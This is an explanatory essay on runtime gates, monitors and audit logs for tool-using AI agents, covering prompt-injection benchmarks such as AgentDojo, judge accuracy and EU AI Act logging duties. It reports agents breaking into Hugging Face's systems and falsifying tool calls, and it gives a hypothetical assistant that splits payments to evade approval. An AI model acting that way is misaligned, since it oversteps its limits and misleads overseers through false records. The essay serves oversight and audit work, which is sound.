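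Counters that only rise have another advantage. Ray proves that a program can check in advance whether a set of rules using them could ever block anything, provided that the rules compare each counter only with fixed limits and meet some further restrictions. If the rules use two counters that can also fall and be tested for zero, no program can check this for every such set of rules. The gate would still work, but the firm could lose a way of finding rules that have no effect.

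A gate cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" by blocking individual payments. A missing confirmation may still arrive later, so the violation never becomes final. The gate has to allow the payment, since it complies if a confirmation follows, but if none comes, the money has already gone. Blocking all payments would keep the rule but would also stop every compliant payment. Some older monitors solve this by holding an action back and releasing it later, but that fails here if the confirmation can come only after the payment.

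If a rule requires each payment to be confirmed within 24 hours, an auditor can tell exactly when it was violated. A gate cannot prevent the violation, because it results from time passing and not from an action the gate could block. The firm could instead forbid new payments to any recipient who has an unconfirmed payment. A gate can enforce that rule, which limits how many payments remain unconfirmed but does not guarantee that any payment gets confirmed.

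### What each kind of rule has to see

Theorem 1 takes the supplied facts as given. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) sorts rules by the facts they require.

| Class of rule | What the gate must see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action-local | The current call | No single payment above 2,000 euros |
| Relational | Earlier events, and the data that connect them to this call | R3 (prior approval of this payment), R4 (nothing sent after this user's revocation) |
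| Metric | Earlier events with reliable times | R2 (the day's total), or an approval less than 24 hours old |
| Content-semantic | The text, and a judgement of its meaning | R1 (no personal data to recipients off the list) |

A rule can combine classes. A gate can check the recipient under R1 using only the current call and the approved list, but someone or something has to interpret the email to check it for personal data.

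Kekatos and colleagues tested how far existing recordings of agents support such rules, without running any agents themselves. They used three public benchmarks: 6,899 runs of OpenAI's GPT-4o from AgentDojo, which covers banking, messaging, travel and office work; 483 harmful sequences from STAC; and 571 records from R-Judge, of which 301 are labelled unsafe. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting data or moving money. In the main STAC test, a program called MonPoly checked the recorded steps against the rules, and two other monitors cross-checked the results.

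In AgentDojo, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 runs in which an attack had succeeded (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). In STAC, they flagged 347 of 483 sequences (71.8%). In R-Judge, they flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. They missed most of the unsafe records largely because the harm in many of them lies in what the text means.

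The AgentDojo result provides little evidence about rules that depend on earlier events. None of its runs contains an approval, so the rule "no payment without approval" flagged every payment. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of risky words would have given the same verdicts. They then examined what each extra field would make possible in the banking tasks.

| Fields in the record | Rule the monitor can check | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
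|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Flag every payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Plus the recipient and earlier payees | Flag payments to recipients with no earlier record | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Plus approval identifiers | Flag payments without a matching approval | No test possible: no approvals in 1,545 runs | No test possible |
| Plus times and system states | Flag approvals that are too old | No test possible: no timestamps | No test possible |

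The payee rule cut false alarms from 11 to six, out of only 25 harmless runs. Across all the models in AgentDojo, it removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless banking runs. It added none, but that isn't evidence in its favour, because it can flag a payment only if the general rule does too. The 75 removed are better evidence that the history of payees is worth supplying. The payee rule also caught fewer attacks, so a firm would have to decide whether having fewer false alarms was worth missing more attacks.

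Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs for timed rules. In one log, under a 24-hour rule, MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export at 48 hours. This shows that MonPoly can apply such a rule, but not how well the rule would work in a firm.

A firm that wants a gate to check for approval has to include a step where a person can give it. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and cannot reply, so nobody can approve anything, and better logging alone would not have produced the missing approvals. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark where the agent must ask before changing data, 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5%) contain the user's permission before the change.

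### Misses and false blocks

Gates for R2, R3 and R4 can in principle make no errors, but a gate for R1 will sometimes be wrong because any program or person checking for personal data makes mistakes. A gate for R1 gives each email a score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless emails.

Ray's Theorem 2 shows that this trade-off has a limit that depends on the information. Let I be the information the gate has, and let f(I, β) be the lowest false-block rate that any method can reach using only I while missing at most a fraction β of violations. The best method ranks actions by how much more likely their information would be if the action were a violation than if it were compliant, and blocks from the top. Combining several models or adding further checks cannot beat f(I, β) if they all use I. If a second set of information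 I′ includes everything in I, then:

f(I′, β) ≤ f(I, β) for every β

The theorem holds because a gate can always ignore extra information. It does not guarantee an improvement, and it applies only to the best possible method, so a particular model may do worse with a longer prompt.

Suppose the office assistant's firm checks 1,000,000 actions under R1, of which 1,000 are violations. Its gate reads the text of each email, misses 5% of violations and blocks 2% of compliant actions. It therefore misses 50 violations and wrongly blocks 19,980 of the 999,000 compliant actions.

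Suppose the gate can also read the approved list. An email to a recipient on the list cannot violate R1, so the gate allows it without judging the text. If 10% of the compliant actions go to recipients off the list, the gate has to judge only those 99,900.

| | Text only | Text and approved list |
|---|---|---|
| Violations blocked | 950 | 950 |
| Violations missed | 50 | 50 |
| Compliant actions blocked | 19,980 | 1,998 |
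| Share of blocked actions that are violations | 4.5% | 32.2% |
| Review time at two minutes per block | 698 hours | 98 hours |

One extra field removes nine tenths of the false blocks without any change to the model. The firm could then lower the gate's threshold to catch more violations. If the lower threshold missed 1% of violations and falsely blocked 10% of the emails it judged, the firm would have 10 misses and 9,990 false blocks, fewer of both than with the text alone. These figures assume that the gate errs as often on emails to unlisted recipients as on other emails. Those emails may well be harder to judge, which would make the reduction smaller. The list must also be current, because a gate using yesterday's copy would still allow emails to a recipient removed this morning.

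Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 short texts from AgentDojo: 97 ordinary user requests and 35 possible attacker goals. Each judge gave each text a risk score. A common way to measure a judge is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attacker goal higher than a randomly chosen user request, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. By this measure, the judges ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. None of the other 22 was reliably better than Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google that scored 0.813.

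Ray then set each judge's threshold from half of the texts and tested it on the other half. For a target of at most 5% misses, all 23 judges had to block everything, because the method needs at least 19 known violations to set a threshold at that level and half of the 35 violations is too few. With a target of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of violations and blocked 78.0% of compliant texts. These texts are instructions without context, not tool calls, so the rates are weak evidence of how a gate would perform in use. The 5% result still shows that a firm that wants to demonstrate a low miss rate for R1 must first collect enough confirmed violations to measure it.

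Another of Ray's experiments tested how much it helps a judge to know the source of a request. Ray built 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same tool call and instruction text, but the instruction came from the user in one and from text returned by a tool in the other. Under the test's policy only the user can authorise an action, so a judge that sees only the call can score no better than 0.5. When Ray also supplied the source, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.967 and one with 3 billion scored 0.561, but one with half a billion stayed at 0.500, no better than without the source.

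A gate can also lose information if it converts a judge's scores to yes or no before combining them. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give an example in which an agent's request to an outside service draws on two messages. A classifier gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of referring to confidential matters. With a threshold of 0.5, both scores become "no" and the request goes out. But the probability that at least one message is confidential would be 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.59 if the two were independent, and could be as high as 0.70 if they were not. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore have the gate keep the scores and use an upper bound that holds whether or not they are independent. Kaptein and colleagues combine several policies with the formula 1 − Π(1 − π), which gives 0.59 here. The formula gives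 the probability of at least one violation only if the policies' errors are independent, which is doubtful when they all read the same email.

A requirement for R1 should include the detector's score, its measured error rate and the number of trials used to measure it. A redaction tool that never failed in 100 independent trials could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

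### Blocking changes what the agent proposes next

Theorem 2 assumes that the gate's decisions do not affect which actions the agent proposes later. But an agent may respond to a block by giving up, asking the user or trying something else. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate. After a block, one always proposes a harmless action and the other may propose a new violation. A gate that has no useful signal and must catch every violation has to block the first step in both systems, and the next step as well in the second. If each of these blocked steps has an even chance of being a violation, the first system has 0.5 false blocks per run on average and the second has one. Logs made without the gate are the same for both systems, so no analysis of those logs can predict the difference.

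Ray also ran an agent on AgentDojo 949 times without a gate and 949 times with each of two gates. Attacks succeeded in 45 runs without a gate. A gate using the 3-billion-parameter judge reduced this to four runs, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A gate using the 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 12% of calls, and attacks succeeded in 30 runs, which was not a statistically significant reduction. In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the 7-billion-parameter gate and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray takes the 22 as proof that the gate changed the course of the runs. Some of them could be ordinary variation between runs, but the constructed example establishes the general point without them.

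Kaptein and colleagues sensibly recommend running a new policy in flag-only mode, where the gate records its verdicts without acting on them. The logs show how many harmless proposals the gate would have stopped, but not what the agent would have done after being blocked. Before relying on the gate, the firm also needs to run trials with blocking switched on, using test accounts.

Palumbo and colleagues tested a gate that was switched on. On AgentDojo, they added a FORGE policy to an agent whose prompt repeated the user's request. The attack success rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of tasks completed in runs without attacks also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. The median running time rose by only about 6%. The main drawback was therefore the drop in completed tasks, which is also the drawback hardest to see in flag-only logs.

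### When information is missing or stale

A gate that lacks a field can block the action, allow it or ask a person. For example, the assistant might propose a payment while the day's totals for R2 are unavailable.

| Response | If the payment would have complied | If it would have broken R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The supplier waits | No loss |
| Allow | No loss | Money leaves the account above the limit |
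| Ask a person | Some staff time and a short delay | Some staff time, plus the loss if the person gets it wrong |

The best choice depends on the costs and on p, the probability that the payment is a violation. Suppose a missed violation costs 5,000 euros, a false block costs 50 euros, and asking a person who always answers correctly costs 5 euros. Allowing then costs 5,000p euros on average, and blocking costs 50(1 − p). Blocking is cheaper than allowing when p is above about 1%, but if a reviewer is available, asking is cheapest for any p between 0.1% and 90%. Ray's version of this calculation adds the expected cost of whatever the agent does after a block.

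The range for asking is so wide because the example assumes a perfect reviewer with unlimited time. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a fleet of agents can generate more requests than people can properly consider, and that a reviewer with a long text to read and little time may simply approve. With R2, a reviewer who sees the same incomplete record as the gate cannot work out the day's total either, so the firm has to give the reviewer another source, such as the bank's website.

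Sometimes a gate can allow part of what an agent requests. *Reconstructive Authority Model* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes that a gate should narrow the agent's permissions when the gate has only some of the information it needs, and stop or postpone the action when it has too little to allow even a narrower action. For R2, suppose the latest total is 3,000 euros and an hour old, and the payment service releases at most 500 euros an hour to any recipient. The true total is then at most 3,500 euros, so a payment of up to 1,500 euros cannot break R2, provided it also fits within the hourly limit. This works only if someone has recorded the age of the total and enforced the hourly limit.

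A rule's author can also decide by accident whether missing information blocks an action. FORGE treats any fact it can't derive as false. A lost approval entry therefore blocks a payment under the rule "block a payment that has no approval", but a lost sensitivity label lets an email through under the rule "block an external email that contains sensitive data". The safer wording for R1 is "allow an email to an unlisted recipient only if a check has found no personal data in it", with blocking as the default. To handle late entries, FORGE waits until its policy engine has received every event that the proposed action depends on.

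The whole gate may also fail. Kaptein and colleagues argue that where the law requires the control, the only acceptable default is to block everything. They recommend backup systems and time limits after which the action is blocked. But for a firm whose only rule is a small spending limit, a day without any payments could easily cost more than the violations it prevents. The guarantee covers only actions that reach the gate, and Palumbo and colleagues explicitly make it conditional on this and on the accuracy of the facts supplied.

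### Does a gate always leave some violation undetectable?

Fernandez makes the much stronger claim that any governance system with finite memory and a local view has some path to a violation that it cannot detect until the violation has happened. Fernandez credits the proof to *From Admission to Invariants*, an earlier paper in the same series.

The claim is false as a statement about every rule. A gate can enforce R4 for one user with a single bit of memory, which it sets when the revocation arrives. If the gate receives every revocation and every attempt to send, it blocks each violation before it happens. R2 is also a counterexample for any fixed set of suppliers, because each counter only needs to hold values up to 5,000 euros. To exclude such cases, any valid proof must assume either that the rule depends on something the gate cannot observe or that it needs more memory than the gate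 has.

The part about a limited view is true whenever the gate's information fails the sufficiency test, and Fernandez's Theorem 5.1 depends on such a failure. The theorem assumes that a system can never prove all the facts that matter, then considers a case in which an unproven fact makes the action invalid. The conclusion follows, but the assumption has to be checked for each rule. For R4, the assumption is false if the firm defines revocation as taking effect when the gate receives it. If revocation takes effect when the user clicks a button, an email could go out before the gate receives the revocation, and Fernandez would be right.

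A gate can also make mistakes because its memory is limited. Suppose the assistant must never pay the same invoice twice, and the gate has m bits of memory, so it can be in at most 2^m states. With m + 1 invoices, there are 2^(m+1) possible sets of invoices already paid, so at least two of these sets leave the gate in the same state. Some invoice is in one of those sets but not the other. When the assistant proposes to pay that invoice, the gate must either allow the payment in both cases or block it in both, so in one case it allows a second payment or blocks a first one. The gate can still prevent every violation by blocking any payment that might be a second one. A firm is unlikely to reach this limit, since an ordinary database can hold millions of invoice numbers.

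The claim is more useful when it specifies which fact a particular gate cannot observe. For R3, one such fact is who was at the keyboard when the finance manager's account approved the payment, because the gate has only the name of the signed-in account.

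## What an audit needs in order to reconstruct what happened

Unlike a gate, an auditor can use what happened after an action, but only what somebody recorded. Suppose a customer complains to a firm that its office assistant emailed her home address to a supplier. The firm's auditor has to establish what the assistant did, in what context, and who was responsible. Nian and colleagues organise an audit around these questions and two more: whether the action complied with the rules, which the auditor may find impossible to decide, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

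### The entries and their fields

| Question | Entry | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| What was done? | Tool call | Tool, full arguments, result, time, run |
| | Refusal or block | Proposed action, whether the model declined it or the gate blocked it, the rule applied, time |
| In what context? | Retry or fallback | The attempt it replaces, and what changed |
| | Approval | Approver, time, the exact version approved |
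| | Versions in force | Model that answered, instructions, tools, rules, retrieved documents as they stood |
| Who was responsible? | Original request | The user or scheduled job that started the run |
| | Hand-off between agents | Sender, receiver, task, permissions passed on |
| | Choice of an add-on | The agent that chose it, its publisher, its version |

The log needs a separate entry for each refusal, because a model that declines a request makes no tool call. An auditor with only a log of tool calls would not learn that an employee had asked for the address, been refused and then reworded the request. An approval entry needs to record the exact version approved, because the assistant could have added the address after the manager read the draft.

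The versions matter most if the auditor wants to test the assistant later. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieved material and serving conditions that produced it. Without this, an auditor who tries to reproduce the email a month later may be testing a different model. Even the right version may write a different email the second time, because its output can depend on random sampling and the state of its tools. The firm therefore can't rely on rerunning the assistant to fill gaps in the log.

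Logs can easily miss hand-offs between agents. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log records B's call but not A's request or the choice of add-on. An auditor would trace the call to B and might wrongly end the investigation there.

A missing log entry is ambiguous. If the log has no approval for an email, either nobody approved it or the log omitted the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase of a run, though they treat the problem as open. If the log is otherwise complete, an approval phase marked as complete but containing no approval would show that nobody approved the email.

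### Measuring coverage and fidelity

Nian and colleagues define measures for how much of this a record contains. The first two concern what was done:

action coverage = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions

record fidelity = the average, over recorded actions, of (required fields kept ÷ required fields)

An audit needs a record of the actions that a policy could apply to, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and hand-offs. The required fields in each record are the fewest that would let an auditor reconstruct the action's effect on the outside world.

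Suppose the office assistant took 200 relevant actions in a week and its log contains 190 of them. Coverage is 190/200 = 0.95. If each recorded action needs eight fields and the log keeps six, fidelity is 6/8 = 0.75. Fidelity is averaged over recorded actions only, so the ten unrecorded actions do not lower it. If they are included, the log holds 1,140 of the 1,600 required fields, or 71%.

Despite both respectable scores, the auditor cannot fully reconstruct any action, because every entry lacks two of the eight required fields. If those two are the text and the attachments, the auditor can establish that the assistant emailed the supplier at 11:00 but not whether the email contained the address. A much better log could have the same scores. If 95 entries had all eight fields and the other 95 had four each, fidelity would still be 0.75, but the auditor could fully reconstruct 95 actions.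 An operator should therefore also report the share of relevant actions with every required field, which is zero in the first log and 47.5% in the second.

The auditor cannot determine what was done in the ten missing actions and can determine it only partly for the other 190, so the auditor cannot support a claim that no email that week disclosed an address. The scores don't measure whether the log includes retries and approvals, so context needs a separate measure, as does responsibility.

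The auditor needs to get the figure of 200 from a source other than the log under test, such as the mail gateway's list of delivered messages, because the log does not contain the missing ten.

### Measuring context and responsibility

Nian and colleagues divide a run into phases, each a stretch of consecutive steps of the same kind. Phase coverage is the fraction of these phases that the auditor can identify from the record. A companion measure, gap burden, is the total length of the missing phases.

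| Phase of the email run | Steps | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading customer records | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| First attempt, which the gate blocks | 2 | No | Yes |
| Rewriting | 3 | No | Yes |
| Approval | 1 | No | No |
| Sending | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| **Phase coverage** | | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| **Gap burden** | | 6 steps | 1 step |

Log B scores far better, but it omits only the approval, and the complaint may depend on that step. Both measures treat phases or steps as interchangeable, so the operator should list the phases the log must always include.

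To establish who is responsible for an action, an auditor traces the chain from whatever carried it out back to the person who started it. In the email run, the chain might go from the email tool to the drafting agent, the coordinating agent and then an employee. Completeness is the share of relevant actions whose whole chain the auditor can recover. The auditor can't recover the chain for an action with no entry, so completeness in the example of 200 actions cannot exceed 0.95.

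A second measure is the average length of the recovered chain, counted backwards from the action to the first gap. If the log omits the coordinating agent, the recovered length is two, even if another file names the employee. This rule is strict but reasonable, because without the missing link the auditor cannot tell whether that employee's request led to this email. When several agents jointly produce an outcome, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a graph of which agents influenced which.

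These chains record who asked for an action and which parts of the system carried it out. They do not show whether an engineer switched off a check last month or a manager ignored an earlier complaint. An auditor who has to assign blame also needs change logs, meeting minutes and interviews.

### The evidence for "Auditable Agents"

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results, all from tools they built themselves. None of the results comes from applying the measures to a working system.

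The first is a scan of the source code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, both of which write software. The scanner reported 617 security findings and classed 269 of them (44%) as critical. Tools that accept unchecked input from the language model accounted for 64% of the findings. Nian and colleagues argue that systems with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to produce the trustworthy evidence an audit needs.

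This is weak evidence about auditability. A tool that runs a malicious command can still log it accurately, so an insecure system may have a good record, unless an attacker can reach the log. It is also unclear how many of the findings are real defects, since the program put only 134 in its highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the program on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it reported 680 findings, and automatic sorting classed 615 (90.4%) as likely false positives. Most of those arose because OpenClaw is designed to trust its extensions, so the rate may differ for the six projects.

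The second result concerns Aegis, the gate with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds in a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, 99% of which took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Aegis also writes a signed record of each call's tool name, arguments, output, time and decision, which distinguishes blocked, pending and approved calls. The auditor could use that record to answer most questions about what happened and some about context. It is weaker on responsibility, because it identifies the immediate executor and the session but not the agents further up the chain. Nian and colleagues present the 8.3 milliseconds as the delay from mediation with protected records, but they don't list signing among the steps included, so the full delay may be longer.

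The third set of results covers what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. In a method called implicit execution tracing, each agent's choice of words carries a faint statistical pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can estimate which agent wrote each part of a final text. Nian and colleagues report tests with four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree.

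| What the auditor recovers | Result |
|---|---|
| Which agent wrote each token (a word or part of one) | 81.8% to 86.7% correct |
| Where each agent's passage begins and ends | Overlap of 0.814 to 0.843 with the true passages |
| The order in which passages by different agents follow each other | Similarity of 0.912 to 0.949 |
| Which agent wrote what, after removal of all agent names | 21.5% to 24.5%, against 0% to 4.2% for other methods |

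The last row is hard to interpret because guessing at random among four to six agents would do about as well, with 17% to 25% correct. The other methods scored well below that range, so the measure probably requires more than picking the right agent from a list.

Even at its best, the method only partly establishes responsibility, because it identifies who wrote the text but not which agent instructed which, or whether an action broke a rule. The operator must also have turned it on before the incident. An operator who planned ahead for that could usually have kept a log, so the method is most useful when text loses its labels as it passes between companies.

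### Deployment records, model internals and outputs compared

Investigators can answer different questions with evidence from different parts of the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's process model sets out what an investigator can collect, preserve, analyse and report with each kind of access. They apply it to their invented incident at a financial firm, in which an assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. They also add a third investigator, a regulator who at first has only the outputs and whatever the firm supplies.

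| | Firm, with deployment records | Provider, with model internals and training data | Regulator, with outputs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can reconstruct | Prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls, policy checks and their order | Whether training examples, altered weights or a hidden trigger could explain the behaviour | A pattern in what the system produced |
| Method | Matching logs; rerunning the parts it controls | Tracing behaviour to training data; comparing weights with a known good copy | Sending test inputs; building a substitute model that imitates the original |
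| Finding in the incident | The suspect retrieved document does not reproduce the steering by itself, and the policy checks ran as configured | Poisoned training examples are linked to the steering | The steering is systematic, but its cause could be the model or its inputs |
| Confidence | Medium | High | Low |

The deployment records are the most useful of the three for answering the questions in an ordinary audit. Model weights do not record Tuesday's email, and the supplier's inbox would prove that the email arrived but not that a gate had blocked an earlier draft. Even on the cause of the steering, the provider's finding depends heavily on its training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that techniques for tracing behaviour to training data or internal values give indications, which are often approximate in large models, and do not automatically prove a cause.

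The provider has also updated the model by the time the regulator examines it, so any test is of the new version, which may behave differently from the one that did the harm. The regulator can ask the provider for the old version, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun find no standard way for providers to disclose such evidence.

Their confidence levels are judgements about a made-up case. They describe the workflow as a first framework that nobody has yet evaluated on a body of real investigations. The levels apply only to the question of cause. The firm's records should justify more confidence about whether the unauthorized transaction took place than the provider's weights do.

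### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking part in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI used the main model involved only for internal research. Goyal and colleagues describe the investigation that followed as the only external one.

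Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings and constraints. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, although the original plan was for two. OpenAI did not pay them, but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

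| Constraint | Terms or extent |
|---|---|
| Questions | Seven, agreed beforehand, including which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, and whether agents concealed their actions |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July 2026 |
| Messages | More than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long |
| Main model | Not available to query: OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it |
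| OpenAI's infrastructure | No direct access, though the investigators could request data |
| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |

The way OpenAI selected the transcripts affected what the investigators could conclude. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection can show what happened during an intrusion, but it does not reliably show how many agents took part or what the others were doing. After the investigators raised the problem, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

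Wijk and colleagues then estimated the coverage of their evidence. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it, because many lacked small parts. This check measures action coverage, using the messages as an independent count. With a sample this small, if 90 of the 100 messages had matched, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

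The investigators also lost time because the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so they had to estimate these. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Over 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified tool calls. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out more successful alterations.

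Three people could not read all of this in six days, so they relied on AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected them. They checked passages by hand where they could, and say the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Operators can reduce dependence on AI by keeping structured entries, since an ordinary program can count approvals or sort actions by time without interpreting a transcript.

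The redactions limit what readers can check. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so some appear only in paraphrase. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes a redaction. They also disclose that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, and this disclosure makes the report more credible, but an auditor whose future access depends on the company's goodwill is in a difficult position.

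The investigation established much of what happened and in what context. It could establish much less about responsibility, because the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how OpenAI responded. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the activity leading up to the breach began in May, before the agreed period. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. That finding comes from OpenAI's technical report, which Wijk and colleagues had not seen before publication and did not set out to confirm.

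METR has also said that a fuller inquiry would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Much of what Wijk and colleagues learned about the agents' aims came from the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before acting. An operator has to decide whether to keep this text in the audit record. The 2026 Singapore Consensus guidance on AI agents asks developers to log reasoning traces, including how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Nian and colleagues leave reasoning out of their list of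 actions to record. They object to recording every latent model state, but that doesn't settle whether to record written reasoning, which is ordinary text that the operator can store if the provider supplies it.

One reason to keep the assistant's reasoning is that it may contain facts recorded nowhere else. Suppose the office assistant makes two payments of 900 euros for one invoice and writes in its reasoning that splitting the amount will avoid the need for approval. From the payment log alone, an auditor might take these for ordinary instalments. With the reasoning, the auditor has strong grounds to look for other split invoices and to ask whether R3 should cover them.

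A reasoning trace proves only that the model wrote those words at that point in the run. If the model wrote "the manager approved this yesterday", the auditor still needs the approval log. A trace that contains nothing suspicious does not clear the assistant either. The Singapore guidance cites research by Anthropic suggesting that reasoning traces do not always reflect the reasoning behind a model's output. This weakens the guidance's request for a log of how retrieved information influenced decisions. A log can show which documents the model received, and the trace can show which ones it mentioned, but neither shows how much those documents influenced a decision.

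The Hugging Face incident offers some support for using reasoning to check other evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents were interested in altering the record of their actions but did not seem interested in altering their reasoning, even though anyone with the full transcript could read both. An auditor could then use the reasoning to detect a false entry in the action log. But about 95% of the agents were copies of one research model, so the pattern may not hold for other models. A model trained under closer scrutiny of its reasoning might also learn to write it differently.

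OpenAI has nevertheless increased its use of this evidence. Fortune reports that the company now examines the reasoning, tool use and actions of agents in training much more closely, and OpenAI's technical report includes chain-of-thought monitoring in its plan of action. Monitoring actions too is sensible because a misleading explanation does not change what a tool call did.

The office assistant's reasoning may repeat any customer data the model has read, so the firm could store it separately from the payment and approval entries, let fewer people read it and delete it sooner. The requirement should make the firm label the reasoning as model output and forbid anyone to use it to fill in a missing approver, time or amount. When the customer complains about her address, the auditor can search the reasoning for the step where the assistant decided to include it, then use the delivered email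 to prove what the supplier received.

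## What a compliance check needs to decide whether a legal duty was met

The email the supplier received can show whether the office assistant broke R1, but not whether the firm broke the law. R1 specifies an action, a list of recipients and a kind of data. A legal duty may apply only to certain firms, limit how often something happens, or require "appropriate" safeguards without defining "appropriate". A checker therefore has to turn the duty into observable conditions before choosing any fields.

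For most duties, the checker can find these conditions by asking whom the duty binds, what triggers it, what it requires, by when, and with what exceptions. The EU AI Act, for example, requires a firm that uses a high-risk AI system to keep the system's logs for at least six months. The checker has to establish whether the system is high-risk, whether this firm is the user, which logs it controls, whether another law sets a different period, and whether entries from six months ago still exist. Only the last condition is about the log's contents, and the checker can test it by picking a payment from an old bank statement and looking for the matching entry.

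The office assistant would probably fall outside this duty, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include paying suppliers or sending email. If the firm started using it to rank job applicants, the duty could apply even though nobody had changed the software. So the checker also needs to know what the firm uses the assistant for, which may not appear in the assistant's technical logs.

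Duties also differ in what the verdict is about, and this determines the evidence.

| Kind of duty | Example | Evidence the check needs | Effect of one missing entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a single decision | Give a refused borrower the specific reasons | The factors behind that refusal, and the notice sent | That refusal may be undecidable |
| About a rate over many decisions | Compare how often a hiring tool selects men and women | The outcome and group of every applicant | The rate shifts slightly |
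| About the operator's own processes | Keep logs, or run a quality management system | Documents, settings, tests, and proof that staff follow the procedures | Often none |

Each duty needs its own verdict, written up in the same form as the requirement for R3. A lender could give every refused applicant accurate reasons and still refuse one group far more often than another, or have an excellent quality manual and still send one applicant the wrong reasons.

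Process duties are the easiest to check on paper. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to maintain a documented quality management system. According to *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (Lagonsin, 2026), the Act does not set out a detailed standard for one, so BSI, the British standards body, published BS EN 18286:2026. A checker can quickly read a firm's procedure for testing new model versions. To find out whether staff follow it, the checker should pick several past version changes from the deployment records and ask for the test report on each.

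### Logging and retention under the EU AI Act

The Act divides record-keeping between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. An operator is normally the deployer, and may also be the provider if it built the system.

Article 12 concerns the system's design. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime (official text, European Commission, *Article 12*). Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the purposes that the logged events must serve. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs (text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), and Article 26(6) sets the matching rule for deployers (summarised by the aai-institute).

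| Article | Who must act | Duty | A test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging of events relevant to finding risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the deployer | Cause a known event and look for its entry |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months | Look for an event known to have happened six months ago |
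| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs for an appropriate period of at least six months | The same test on the deployer's logs |

Under Article 19, other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the retention period. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

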